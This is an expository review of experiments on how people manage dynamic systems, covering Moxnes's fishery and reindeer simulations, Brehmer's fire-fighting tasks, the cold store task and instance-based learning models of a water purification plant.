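*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998) reports an experiment in which 83 people separately managed the same simulated fish stock. Most worked in the Norwegian fisheries sector, and they included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers. Each participant had exclusive rights to a stock that had not yet been fished. On average they built a fleet 60 per cent larger than the optimum and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level.

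Boats are also a stock, and they remain after the owner stops buying them. Moxnes compares this to filling a glass through a funnel. Someone who forgets the water in the funnel turns off the tap only when the glass is full, and the glass overflows. He and a colleague found the same mistake among high-school students using a drinking simulator, in which the stomach acts as the funnel. The students aimed for a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre and overshot it by an average of 86 per cent.

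The fishery participants' decisions fitted a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing. This rule leads to too many boats because a larger fleet can catch more at first even when it will catch less in the long run. Suppose each boat catches 1 per cent of the fish a year and boats cost nothing. With the growth figures above, the best fleet has 20 boats. It catches 200 tonnes in its first year and 100 a year once the stock has settled at 500. A fleet of 32 boats, 60 per cent too many, catches 320 tonnes in its first year but eventually only 64 a year, from a stock of 200. Moxnes's participants seem to have noticed the problem in time to limit their fishing, since their fish stocks fell much less than this, but by then they had paid for boats they didn't need.

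Moxnes's statistical test did not reject the rule, but other rules may also explain the participants' decisions. The participants also had only uncertain information about how fast the fish grew, so the experiment does not show whether they overinvested because they misunderstood the system or because they lacked information. It does show that overinvestment can occur without rivals. Historical catches cannot show this, because in Moxnes's simulations a single owner who follows profits can overshoot as severely as an open-access fleet.

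### Reindeer on a depleted pasture

Moxnes moved from fish to reindeer in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. He had 48 people set reindeer quotas for West Finnmark, in far northern Norway, for 12 simulated years. Reindeer live mainly on lichen in winter, and earlier overgrazing had severely depleted it. Participants were asked to maximize their long-run income.

All the participants overgrazed. The best policy would have earned 1,184 million Norwegian kroner, and they earned an average of 342 million, or 29 per cent of that. Half of them earned less than a tenth of what was possible, though the best participant came within 7 per cent of the optimum.

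Moxnes also gave half of the participants exact figures for how much lichen grows back at each level. They earned an average of 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the others, so missing information explains a good deal of the failure. But even this group earned only 43 per cent of the possible income. A detailed description of how lichen develops made no significant difference, and a negative interaction between treatments led Moxnes to suspect that some people had received too much information at once.

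The participants who did better set quotas according to how fast the lichen was changing. They cut the quota about a year and a half after the lichen shrank. This rule reduces overgrazing, but it gives no reason to act when the lichen is stable at a very low level. In the fishery example, an owner who catches 84 tonnes a year from a stock of 300 will see no change and never find out that the sea could provide 100.

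### One stock and perfect figures

In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes describes a later, much simpler version of the task. The participant owns a pasture and chooses a herd size for each of 15 years, aiming for the largest herd that the pasture can feed forever. The participant can buy or sell animals freely, so the lichen is the only stock. The measurements are exact, and nothing varies by chance.

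The previous owner increased the herd from 1,150 to 1,850 animals over 15 years, and the lichen thinned from 50 millimetres to 24.4. Participants could see the herd size and lichen thickness for each of those years and knew that 1,000 animals eat 4 millimetres of lichen a year, so they could work out how much the lichen grew. In the previous owner's last year, 1,850 animals ate 7.4 millimetres and the lichen thinned by 2.5, so it must have grown 4.9 millimetres. Repeating the calculation for other years shows that growth peaks at 5 millimetres a year when the lichen is 30 millimetres thick, enough to feed 1,250 animals. The best plan is to keep no animals in the first year, 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from then on. Moxnes knew from earlier experiments that hardly anyone does this calculation.

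Thirty-three students starting a master's programme in system dynamics kept an average of 1,701 reindeer each in the first year. A herd that size eats 6.8 millimetres of lichen a year, while the lichen grows by less than 5. After ten years, their lichen was 12 millimetres thick on average.

Moxnes thinks many participants believed that each herd size goes with a particular thickness of lichen, so that a constant herd means constant lichen. This is a form of stock-flow failure, and here it leads to bad decisions as well as wrong answers on paper. Every year's figures contradicted the belief, because the lichen kept thinning even after a small cut in the herd. Participants responded by cutting their herds further, but always in reaction to lichen they had already lost. Each participant had only one attempt, so the experiment does not show whether practice would have helped, as it did in the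 beer game.

### Two experts who disagree

Real managers can ask experts, but experts often contradict one another. Moxnes gave the same task to 134 other people and showed each one advice from two experts. The participants were 42 military personnel on a logistics course and 92 students of system dynamics. One expert, whom Moxnes calls the populist, recommended keeping 1,800 reindeer for the first few years and watching what happened. Given the lichen's growth curve, a herd kept at that size would run out of lichen in about seven years.

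The other expert recommended the best plan, which was to remove the whole herd for a year and then rebuild it gradually. For 64 participants, this expert wrote like an activist and blamed the previous owner's greed. For the other 70, the expert wrote like a systems analyst and explained that the lichen had shrunk because grazing exceeded growth.

| Advice | Average herd in first year | Lichen after ten years |
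|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 mm |
| Populist and activist | 1,240 | 25 mm |
| Populist and systems analyst | 1,450 | 19 mm |
| Best plan | 0 | 30 mm |

Only 8 per cent of those who received advice removed the whole herd, and Moxnes estimates that the advice had no effect on 56 per cent. The activist, who gave no reasons specific to this pasture, had significantly more influence than the analyst. The analyst did better with students who had already had 9 to 15 hours of teaching on stocks and flows. Even these students did no better with the analyst's explanation than their classmates did with the activist's accusations.

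The improvement may not mean that participants understood the pasture better. Quite a few chose a herd near 900, halfway between the two recommendations, which helped only because the good advice was so extreme. The group that received no advice came from Moxnes's earlier study, so people were not assigned to it at random. It was also reasonable for participants to refuse to remove every animal when the two experts disagreed. *Democracies must deal with misleading advice regarding complex problems* reports a later experiment in which expert advice reduced people's tendency to wait and see, but most of the benefit disappeared when they also received misleading advice.

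### Misunderstanding or missing information

Hey and colleagues separated the two causes more cleanly. They had 121 people each manage a stock alone for 100 rounds. They called it a "fictitious resource" so that nobody would take less out of pity for fish. The stock followed the logistic equation with a growth rate of 1.5 and started at its capacity of 1,000 units. The best plan is to take 500 units in the first round, 375 in each of the next 98 and everything left in the last, for a total of 38,125.

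Some participants had an on-screen calculator that showed how any catch they were considering would affect the stock. Some saw the exact size of the stock, while others saw that figure multiplied by a random number between 0.75 and 1.25. Hey and colleagues also devised a cautious rule for each condition, using only the information that condition provided. The table gives the catch as a share of the maximum.

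| What participants knew | Cautious rule | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and exact stock | 100% | 87% |
| Growth, but only a rough figure for the stock | 99.7% | 73% |
| Exact stock, but not growth | 98.6% | 66% |
| Rough stock only | 85% | 40% |

Participants clearly did better with better information. But those who lacked either the growth or the exact stock lost more than a quarter of the possible catch, when they could have lost almost none of it. Most of their loss came from not making full use of the information they had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because Hey and colleagues designed their rules knowing that growth has a single peak and did not tell the participants. That disadvantage did not apply to people with the calculator and the exact stock, who still lost 13 per cent.

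Schaffernicht, López–Astorga and colleagues draw a distinction that may explain this. In *Beyond Misperception*, they use a task based on Moxnes's reindeer experiment to separate people who misunderstand a system from people who fail to think through the relevant possibilities.

Hey and colleagues' participants did not generally overuse the resource. When they knew neither the growth nor the exact stock, 90 per cent took too little, and half took almost nothing for most of the game. The researchers suggest that these people thought a larger stock always grows faster, though they may have just been cautious. In the other conditions, about as many took too much as too little. Three people who knew the growth but had only a rough figure for the stock wiped it out within 19 rounds, because they took less than the figure on the screen but more than actually existed.

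The starting point may partly explain the difference from Moxnes's results. Hey and colleagues started with a full stock, and many participants left it nearly full, while Moxnes started with an overgrazed pasture, and most participants went on overgrazing it. Both groups may have adjusted too little from the initial conditions. The 1998 fishery also started with a full stock, but rising profits gave participants a reason to expand.

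### The dispute over reindeer in Finnmark

Norway's real reindeer policy has long been based on the concern that herds will outgrow their pastures. A 1933 law allowed the government to limit reindeer numbers, and in 2014 the government began threatening herders who exceeded the limits with severe fines. Marin and colleagues argued in 2020 that the policy relies too heavily on density, the number of reindeer per square kilometre. In *Unfounded claims about productivity beyond density for reindeer pastoralism systems*, Audun Stien and colleagues defend the role of density and accuse Marin's group of mishandling the data.

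Much of the argument is about how well reindeer density explains the slaughter weight of young males. Marin and colleagues found that it explained 24 per cent of the variation. Stien and colleagues found 47 per cent for 1998 to 2019, after leaving out small samples and a district that slaughters after the autumn rut, when males lose weight. Both sides accept that weather also matters, but Moxnes's simulated pasture had no weather, and its growth curve was more regular than the real one. The fencing experiment in *Misreading or living in denial?* found that lichen cover declined with reindeer density, but too little to matter much biologically. In sheltered forest areas, fenced plots had more lichen where there were more reindeer.

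Misperception alone does not explain the conflict. In a survey by Norway's national broadcaster after the government began enforcing the limits, 26 of 27 district leaders in West Finnmark agreed that there were too many reindeer. According to Stien and colleagues, the conflict was over how the government set the limits, enforced the cuts and divided them among owners. Dividing the cuts is much closer to the commons problem that Moxnes had removed from his experiments. The experiments may help explain how the herds became too large, but not why people who agree on a reduction find it hard to carry out.

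The two sides also value different things. Marin and colleagues point out that West Finnmark produces more meat per square kilometre than any other reindeer region in Norway, while Stien and colleagues cite its high calf losses and low incomes. Two herders who understand the pasture equally well could still choose different herd sizes if one wants the most meat from the land and the other wants heavy, healthy animals.

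## Forest fires and a cold store: acting on late feedback

The reindeer owners in Moxnes's study received exact figures every year, and the pasture did not change until they had decided. Berndt Brehmer chose forest fires because a fire keeps spreading while the person in charge thinks, and because orders and reports take time.

### The fire chief

Buchner notes that researchers first used this kind of scenario in military work, with a different cover story. Most of the results below come from NEWFIRE, a version that Leif Løvborg of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory designed with Brehmer in 1991.

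The participant plays a fire chief with eight firefighting units and a map of forest divided into 18 by 18 squares, with a base near the middle. A spotter plane reports fires immediately and without error, so a burning square turns red on the map. To send out a unit, the chief clicks on it and then on a square. The unit travels one square per time unit, spends one time unit getting ready and then fights any fire in its square, sending a message at each stage. The fire spreads with the wind. The map changes every 10 or 20 seconds, whether or not the chief has done anything.

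Two units in the same square put out a fire no faster than one, so the chief must predict which squares will be burning when the units arrive and send one unit to each. A round ends when the fire is out, when the whole forest has burnt or when the fire reaches the base. The main score is the number of squares lost.

### Three ways of being late

Suppose a fire spreads in a circle whose radius grows by 1 unit per time step. At radius 2, its front is about 13 units long. If a report of the fire at that size reaches the chief two steps late, the radius is already 4 and the front is about 25 units long. If the crews then need four steps to get there, the radius is 8 and the front is about 50 units long when they arrive. A chief who sends enough crews for the fire in the report sends a quarter of what is needed.

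Each step of delay adds about 6 units to the fire front, whether the delay is dead time before the crews respond, the time constant of their journey and work, or a late report. Brehmer and Elg point out in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* that all three look the same to the decision maker, who gives an order and sees no result for a while. The decision maker needs more information about the task to tell them apart.

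These delays require different responses. To allow for dead time and time constants, the chief has to send enough crews for the larger fire they will face later. When reports are late, the chief has to do this and also wait for news before judging whether the crews have failed. Suppose the chief sends four of eight units and they start work on time, but the report arrives two steps late. A chief who takes the silence for failure will send the other four and have none left for the next fire.

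Brehmer's experiments in the late 1980s and early 1990s, some of them with R. Allard, compared these delays. Participants coped best with time constants. According to Brehmer and Nählinder, they did so by quickly learning to send many units to every fire, and to send them fast.

### Do people learn how long things take?

A fast, massive response could mean that participants had learned how far a fire would spread before the units arrived, or that they were sending whatever they had. Brehmer and Nählinder separated these possibilities by mixing fires that needed one unit with fires that needed four. The one-unit fires started one or two squares from the nearest unit, and the four-unit fires five or six squares away.

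Ten students each fought 28 fires. On average, they sent 4.2 units to each distant fire, which was nearly right, and 3.2 to each close one, which was three times as many as needed. They lost only one square to each close fire, the best possible result, but 5.7 squares to each distant fire, where the right commands would have kept the loss to four.

The students had also found a way round the problem. They used the 40 seconds before each fire started to spread nearly all their units over the map. Most fires were then close to a unit, so the students had less need to know how long a long journey takes. Many cities do the same when they require fire stations to be within a fixed travelling time of every building.

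In a second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder told 40 other students not to move any unit until a fire had started. These students sent the same number of units to close and distant fires. With practice, the number they sent to both in the first ten seconds rose from 1.6 to 2.5. That is the average of one and four, so they had the overall number right but did not adjust it for distance. The students who lost the least forest sent more units early than those who lost the most, but were no better at telling the two kinds of fire apart.

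This second group also lost far more forest, an average of 38 squares per fire in the final rounds, against 2 for the students who could position their units beforehand. Some of that gap comes from the scoring. When the base burnt, Brehmer and Nählinder counted all 324 squares as lost in the second experiment but excluded the round in the first. Losing the base in one round out of ten adds about 32 squares to the average. It is safer to compare how often the base burnt. This happened in 2 of 280 rounds in the first experiment and 84 of 800 in the second.

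Even this comparison has a weakness, because the first experiment may not have been the harder one. Brehmer and Nählinder argue that it was, since 43 per cent of its rounds had two fires, compared with 35 per cent in the second. But by their own description, the first experiment had seven such rounds out of 28, which is 25 per cent. The map also changed twice as fast in the second experiment. Positioning units early probably helped, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

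The number of units sent in the first ten seconds may also understate what the students knew. Moving a unit takes two mouse commands, and Brehmer and Elg allowed 2.5 seconds for each command when they later computed the best response to a fire. Some students who had decided on four units may have run out of time.

Brehmer and Elg avoided that problem by stopping each fire after the participant's first commands. Forty-six students at Uppsala had to decide whether a fire needed one unit or two. They first practised on 60 fires. After each decision they learned whether it was right, and if it was wrong they had to watch the correct solution. For half the students, 80 per cent of the practice fires needed two units, and for the others 80 per cent needed one. All then took a test of 30 fires, half of each kind, without feedback.

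| Practice | Sent two units when the fire needed two | Sent two units when it needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit fires | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-unit fires | 73% | 16% |

Brehmer and Elg conclude that the students did not learn the time constants and followed a rule of "better safe than sorry", sending two units when in doubt. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Both groups sent two units much more often when two were needed than when one was, so they had learned a good deal about how far a fire spreads. Only the first group fits the cautious rule. The second group sent too few units to 27 per cent of the fires that needed two, and too many to only 16 per cent of those that needed one. Each group leaned towards the answer that had usually been right during practice.

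### A dial that acts late

Sending an extra fire engine does little harm, but in the cold store task from Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner's *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System* (1987), too much action is as bad as too little. The participant manages a supermarket whose cold store is full of dairy products. The automatic temperature control has broken down, so the participant has to set the temperature by hand. There is only one control and one goal, but the temperature also changes by itself, its course over time is non-linear, and each setting takes effect late. In the original study, only about 20 per cent of participants coped adequately, according to *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*.

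People can learn a false rule from a dial that acts late. Suppose a cold store is at 12 degrees with its dial set to 12, and the manager wants it at 4. The manager doesn't know that each hour the temperature moves halfway towards the dial setting from two hours earlier. The manager turns the dial down by 4 every hour while the store is too warm, and up by 4 every hour while it is too cold.

For two hours nothing happens. After five hours the store is at 3.5 degrees and the dial is at −8. The manager now turns the dial up twice, and the temperature falls to −0.3 and then to −4.1. Six hours after the first correction, the store is too warm again. The manager turns the dial down twice, and the temperature rises to 8.2 and then 12.1. The temperature has moved in the opposite direction after all four turns, which suggests that turning the dial up cools the store. If the manager had set the dial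 to 4 at the start and left it alone, the store would have been at 4.5 degrees after six hours.

The dial is simple, and this manager has watched it closely. But the manager mistakenly pairs each setting with the next reading, which comes before that setting has taken effect. Changing the dial more often makes things worse, because it mixes up the effects of several settings.

People who control such systems outside the laboratory, like doctors adjusting blood pressure with drugs, often plot the readings on a graph. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, suggested that a graph might help either by saving people from having to remember past readings or by letting them see the pattern and work out a strategy. To test this, they had 80 people control the cold store for 100 time steps, half with a graph and half without. Half of each group had first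 practised with a graph, and half without, on a palm house that differed from the cold store only in its story, target and starting values. If a graph helps people find a strategy, those who practised with one should do better on the cold store even without it. If it only saves them from remembering readings, they should lose that advantage when the graph is removed. Their short report describes this test but gives no results.

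### A failure to understand, or a sensible rule

Brehmer and Nählinder say they do not know whether people cannot learn time constants or are content to manage without them. People may be content because sending too many units can be less costly than sending too few. In the second experiment, a moving unit cost 2 money units per time unit and a waiting one cost 1, so sending three spare units three squares out and leaving them there for five time units cost 33. Suppose that sending too few lets the fire reach the base one time in five, destroying 324 squares each time. The average loss is then about 65 squares. A chief who cannot tell which kind of fire it is should therefore send the extra units, unless a square of forest is worth less than about half a money unit.

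The students in that experiment could see the running cost on the screen and had been told to keep it low, but they still sent the same number of units to both kinds of fire. This counts against the idea that they could have learned the difference but did not bother, although nothing suggests that their pay depended on the cost.

Brehmer and Nählinder offer a third possibility, that people understand the dynamics in general but estimate the quantities poorly. A fire chief can know that a fire will be bigger when the crews arrive, but not how much bigger. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest measuring the two abilities separately. On this view, people respond early and massively because their idea of the delay is correct but rough.

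How well a rough idea works depends on the system. It works for fires because they are visible, sending extra units does little harm, and a fire that is out stays out. It would stop working if a second fire broke out while all the units were at the first. In the cold store, a massive response to a warm reading freezes the milk, so *Cultural differences* predicted that cautious adapting would work best and extreme swings worst. Overreacting also does harm in the beer game, because every extra case ordered eventually arrives.

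Other work on fire simulations also suggests that performance depends more on what people do than on what they know in general. In *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, Güss, Tuason and Orduña watched 103 students in the Philippines play WINFIRE, in which 15 fires break out in 11 minutes and the player, as fire chief, has 12 units. They counted spreading the units out before the first fire as a planning strategy. Together, the strategies they recorded predicted how much forest people saved, and people used the successful ones more on their second attempt. *Fire and Ice* (2011), which used both WINFIRE and the cold store in five countries, found that strategies predicted performance better than intelligence or experience with computers.

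### What delay does to learning

Practice helps people control a system with delays, which suggests that they can take delay into account to some extent. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making: Information Utilization and Future Planning* (2006), Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor in the beer game 20 times. Customer demand rose and fell in the same order in every game, but the timing of the changes shifted at random by up to two weeks, so players could not simply memorise the dates. Average costs fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth.

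Half of the players thought aloud during these three games. On average, they mentioned beer already on its way about twice in the first game and six to seven times in the last. By then they also talked much less about their current stock. When Fu and Gonzalez removed unnecessary figures from the screen, a new group's first game cost only 218. The players were learning to allow for the delay, though it helped that the screen showed the beer on its way and that demand always followed the same sequence.

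Practice helps less when people have to choose a strategy and delayed feedback makes it hard to tell which is better. Suppose a firm can follow plan A, which earns 10 a quarter from the start, or plan B, which earns 4 a quarter for six quarters and 20 a quarter after that. A manager who tries each for a year will see A earn 40 and B earn 16, and will choose A. Over five years A earns 200 and B earns 304, but a manager who drops B after a year never sees its earnings rise.

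*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports this pattern in two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both general participants and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns, even when better ones were available. Delay and uncertainty together also made people stick with the strategy they had first believed in. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than other participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected.

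*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an earlier abstract on the same kind of simulation, reports that random variation in the results hurt learning only when delays were short. One explanation is that, with long delays, people learn so little from their results that making those results less reliable hardly matters.

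## The water purification plant: learning from remembered cases

Practice taught beer-game players to allow for deliveries already on the way, but we can't tell from their costs what they remembered from one game to the next. Several researchers had proposed that people control the sugar factory by using a look-up table of past situations. Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University turned that idea into instance-based learning theory, a general account of how people learn to control changing systems. They developed it on a simulated water purification plant, where a person makes about 40 decisions in eight minutes.

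### Running the plant

The simulated plant is based on a mail-sorting centre. Lerch had studied operators at the United States Postal Service, who choose which sorting machines to run so that the mail meets its dispatch deadlines. In the simulation, water replaces the mail and pumps replace the machines.

In the task Gonzalez and Quesada describe, the operator sees 22 tanks, each with two pumps, and a list of deadlines. Water enters the tanks at times the operator does not know in advance, and the pumps move it towards a deadline, often through further tanks. Only five pumps can run at once. A pump moves a gallon every two simulated minutes. After it stops, the operator has to wait ten minutes before starting it or another in its place. The simulated day lasts from 2 to 10 o'clock and takes eight real minutes. The score is the percentage of the 1,080 gallons that the operator processes on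 time.

One pump takes a simulated hour to empty a tank of 30 gallons. An operator who starts all five pumps on tanks that could have waited has none left when more urgent water arrives, and may not see the consequences until the deadline passes. In preliminary experiments people processed about 76 per cent of the water on their first run, so roughly 260 gallons were late. After more than 50 runs they levelled off at about 95 per cent.

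Gonzalez and Quesada had 64 students run the plant 18 times over three days, with water arriving in the same amounts at the same times in every run. The students improved significantly. By the last run, they started pumps about 15 simulated minutes later than in the second run on one group of tanks, mostly near the end of the pipes, and about 7 minutes earlier on tanks whose water had further to travel.

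Time pressure made learning harder. In Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999), *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, 33 people practised on an earlier version of the plant called Pipes. For two days, one group did six eight-minute runs a day and the other did two 24-minute runs, so both practised for the same total time. On the third day, everyone did six fast runs. The slow group improved more, although it had done a third as many practice runs. The slow start helped mainly people who scored low on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Lerch and colleagues think that a fast pace uses up the mental capacity people need to reflect on their decisions and remember them. The difference between high and low scorers is less certain than the overall result, because there were about eight people in each combination of pace and score.

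### Five mechanisms

In *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) propose that people learn such tasks through five mechanisms.

The first is *instance-based knowledge*. People store each decision as an instance made up of the situation, the action and its utility, which is how good the result was or is expected to be. An operator might remember that a tank held 26 gallons an hour before its deadline, that they started a pump, and that the pumping finished with eight minutes to spare.

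Later the operator sees a tank with 24 gallons and 65 minutes left. Situations in a plant rarely repeat exactly, so the operator looks for a close match and recalls the earlier tank. Gonzalez and colleagues call this *recognition-based retrieval*.

On the first run, the operator has nothing to recall, so they choose at random or follow a rule of thumb, such as emptying the fullest tank. As instances accumulate, the operator relies on them more and on the rule of thumb less. The theory's term for this shift is *adaptive strategies*. But an operator who meets a situation unlike any in memory may do best to return to a general rule.

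The clock keeps running, so the operator cannot assess all 22 tanks before acting. Under *necessity-based choice*, they assess one option after another and at some point stop and choose the best so far. The order in which they look at the tanks can therefore affect which one they choose.

Finally, *feedback updates* change the utility of stored instances once the results are known. Lerch and colleagues' early model updated its estimates of urgency this way. If no water was late, it lowered its estimate for the tanks it had dealt with, because they could have waited. If a lot of water was late, it raised the estimate.

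Delays make feedback hard to interpret. When 30 gallons miss the 5 o'clock deadline, any of a dozen earlier decisions may be responsible. Gonzalez and Quesada think people stop improving before they reach a perfect score because they keep repeating decisions that work fairly well and cannot tell which ones to change.

### What a remembered outcome is worth

The theory borrows its mathematics from ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thinking that psychologists have tested against hundreds of experiments. Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez (2010), in *Instance-based Learning*, reduced the theory to a version small enough for a spreadsheet. Their program uses three formulas to choose repeatedly between two options, such as two buttons that pay out money, and learns only from the results.

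activation of outcome i: A = ln Σ (t − tₚ)^(−d) + σ ln((1 − γ) / γ)

retrieval probability of outcome i: P = e^(A/τ) / Σ e^(A/τ)

blended value of an option: V = Σ P × x

- **t** is the number of the present round, and **tₚ** is each earlier round in which the outcome occurred. The first sum runs over all those rounds.
- **d** is the decay, or how fast memories fade.
- **σ** is the amount of noise in memory, and **γ** is a random number between 0 and 1.
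- **τ**, often called the temperature, sets how strongly retrieval favours the most active memories. Lejarraga and colleagues set it to σ × √2. The sum below the line runs over all the outcomes the person has seen from that option.
- **x** is the size of the outcome, for example the money won.

Suppose an option paid 10 one round ago and 4 four rounds ago, with no noise, a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1. The recent outcome contributes 1^(−0.5) = 1, and the older one contributes 4^(−0.5) = 0.5. Their retrieval probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the option's value is 10 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 8. This is higher than the plain average of 7 because the more recent outcome has more weight. Repetition also adds weight. If the option had also paid 4 sixteen rounds ago, that outcome would contribute 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the value would fall to about 7.4.

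The program picks the option with the higher value. To make it try both at first, Lejarraga and colleagues give each option an imaginary memory of an outcome better than any it can produce. In their example, one button pays $4 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while the other always pays $3. Both start with a remembered $30. In the first round the program tries the risky button and wins $4, which lowers that button's value to about $8, so in the second round it tries the safe one. The imaginary memories fade within a few rounds.

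A plant also has situations, and an old instance counts for less if its situation was different. In Gonzalez and Lebiere, *Instance-Based Cognitive Models of Decision-Making*, a match score allows for this:

match score = A − MP × Σ (1 − similarity)

Here similarity runs from 0 to 1 for each feature of the situation, and MP is a penalty for mismatch. Suppose MP is 1, the outcome of 10 in the example came from a situation 0.3 similar to the present one, and the outcome of 4 came from an identical one. Using match scores instead of activations gives the two outcomes about equal weight, so the option is worth about 7 instead of 8.

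### How well the models fit

Gonzalez and Lebiere report that a model of the plant built on this theory reproduced the average improvement of human operators over 18 runs with an r² of 0.90, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in their average scores from run to run. This fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because many models of learning produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, as the human curve does. Gonzalez and Lebiere also show only the best fit.

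Another of these models controlled Broadbent's simulated city traffic about as well as people did (r² = 0.73). It stored pairs of inputs and outputs, with no information about which variables affected which. Each run began with the instances that one participant had collected while exploring, so the model did not need a way to choose what to try first.

Lejarraga and colleagues ran a stricter test by setting the model's two free values on one set of problems and then keeping them unchanged. They used the Technion Prediction Tournament, a competition for models of how people choose between a sure amount and a gamble they know only from experience. Entrants could adjust their models to 60 problems and then had to predict choices in 60 others. The small model came closer to people's average choices than any of the entries, although Lejarraga and colleagues built it after the competition ended.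 The winning entry was also an instance-based model.

They then applied the same model, with the same parameter values, to a 1961 experiment in which people predicted which of two lights would come on. The table shows the problems in which both lights carried the same reward and the same penalty. RELACS is a rival model with four free parameters, in which people switch among three strategies.

| How often the light came on | People predicted it | Instance model | RELACS |
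|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% | 84% | 96% |

The instance model predicted the correct order but underestimated how often people would choose the more common lights. Across all 27 problems, its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for RELACS.

The instance model did best when the odds changed. In a study by Rakow and Miler, 40 people chose 100 times between two gambles, and over 40 of those rounds the chance of winning one gamble rose or fell by one percentage point a round. The instance model's average predictions for the four problems were typically off by 3 percentage points. The tournament's benchmark model, which did well when the odds were constant, was off by 13.

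The model adapts quickly because it forgets quickly. The decay fitted to the tournament data was 5, ten times the usual 0.5. The noise was also much higher than usual, which partly cancels the effect. Without the random term, the option that gave 10 and then 4 in the example above would be worth about 9.8 with the fitted values and about 9.3 with the usual ones. But if each task can have its own rate of forgetting, a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory. Gonzalez and Lebiere similarly warn against adjusting a model after seeing the data and ask for predictions in advance.

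### Instances or rules

The rival view is that practice teaches people rules. On this view, an operator who learns to start early on water that has far to travel should be able to apply that rule in a different plant.

Lerch and colleagues looked for rules directly by comparing every decision in Pipes with the one that standard scheduling rules would produce. One rule is to deal first with the tank that has the least slack, meaning time to spare. Suppose a pump moves a gallon in two minutes. A tank with 30 gallons due in 100 minutes has 40 minutes of slack, and one with 10 gallons due in 50 minutes has 30, so under the rule the second tank comes first even though it holds less water. With practice, people followed this rule less and less. The decline was steepest in the slow group, which learned most. But people with low Raven scores who had only fast practice came to follow the rule more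 closely, and they learned least.

Lerch and colleagues conclude that good learners stop using rules and rely on remembered instances. But people may instead have switched from the textbook rule to a better one that the researchers did not test. The events in Pipes were also identical in every run, so anyone who remembered when and where the water arrived could do better than someone following a general rule. Memory may not have this advantage in tasks where events change from run to run.

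Gonzalez and Quesada measured how closely each decision resembled the corresponding one in the previous run, based on both the time of the decision and the amount of water in the tank. One student started a pump on a particular tank at 6.30 in the first run, 2.52 in the second and 2.27 in the third, and the tank held less water each time. The similarity was about 0.5 between the first two decisions and about 0.9 between the second and third.

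Students' decisions became more similar from run to run with practice, and students whose decisions were more similar scored higher. Similarity explained 18.5 per cent of the differences between students. The 12 best performers made consistent decisions almost from the beginning, while the 12 worst took several runs to become consistent. The theory predicts this pattern if people reuse decisions that worked, but students who followed a good rule would also be consistent, because the same rule applied to the same water gives the same decisions. Success could also have led to consistency, since a student whose first run happened to go well had a good reason to repeat it.

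Some of the evidence favours rules. In the sugar factory research, people who dealt with the salient computer person coped with situations they had never met, which a look-up table cannot explain. In the experiment with lights, when both lights carried the same reward and penalty, the best policy was to always predict the more common one. If a light comes on in 70 per cent of rounds, someone who always predicts it is right 70 per cent of the time, but someone who predicts it in 70 per cent of rounds is right only 58 per cent of the time. A few participants ended up with the best policy, and Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that they made the average more extreme than the model predicted. But these participants can't account for the whole difference. Even if a quarter of the participants had always chosen the 90 per cent light, the others would have had to choose it about 95 per cent of the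 time to produce the observed average, whereas the model predicts 84 per cent.

The models themselves contain rules, such as the rule of thumb for the first run and the instruction to retrieve similar instances, so the two sides disagree mostly about what improves with practice. As with the beer game, testing operators on a new pattern would help settle this, because those who had only stored instances of the old pattern should lose most of their advantage over beginners. Gonzalez and Quesada expected past decisions to help less when the environment is unpredictable, and wrote that they were running a study to test this.

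### Who decides what is similar

An instance helps only if the person recognises when it applies, and the theory leaves the modeller to specify how they do so. Suppose an operator has one pump free and a tank with 20 gallons due in an hour. They remember waiting half an hour before starting on two earlier tanks. One had 20 gallons due in three hours, and waiting did no harm. The other had 40 gallons due in an hour, and the water was late. If the operator judges similarity by the amount of water, they will wait. If they judge it by the deadline, they will start at once, which is right because the pump needs 40 minutes to move 20 gallons. A modeller could avoid the problem by describing every tank by its slack, the time to spare after pumping, but then the model would get the scheduling rule from the modeller instead of learning it from experience.

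Gonzalez and Quesada's similarity measure shows how much the choice of measure matters. It counts each gallon as two minutes and adds the total to the time, so starting a pump at 3 o'clock on a tank of 40 gallons counts as identical to starting it at 4 o'clock on a tank of 10. An operator is unlikely to see those as the same situation. Gonzalez and Lebiere acknowledge the general difficulty when they describe case-based decision theory, a related theory in economics whose founders treat similarity as a matter of subjective judgement.

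New conditions are also a problem, because the blended value is a weighted average and so always lies between the worst and best outcomes in memory. In the model, a person who has seen an option pay only 4 and 10 can never expect it to pay 15. Rakow and Miler's study does not test this, because the odds drifted but the possible wins and losses stayed the same.

### Predicting other people

A model that imitates a person's memory might also predict what that person will do next. Lebiere and Robert West tried this in 1999 with rock-paper-scissors. Their program stored short sequences of the opponent's moves, used them to guess the next move and played the one that would beat it. People beat a version that remembered only the opponent's last move, by about the same margin as a version that remembered the last two moves did.

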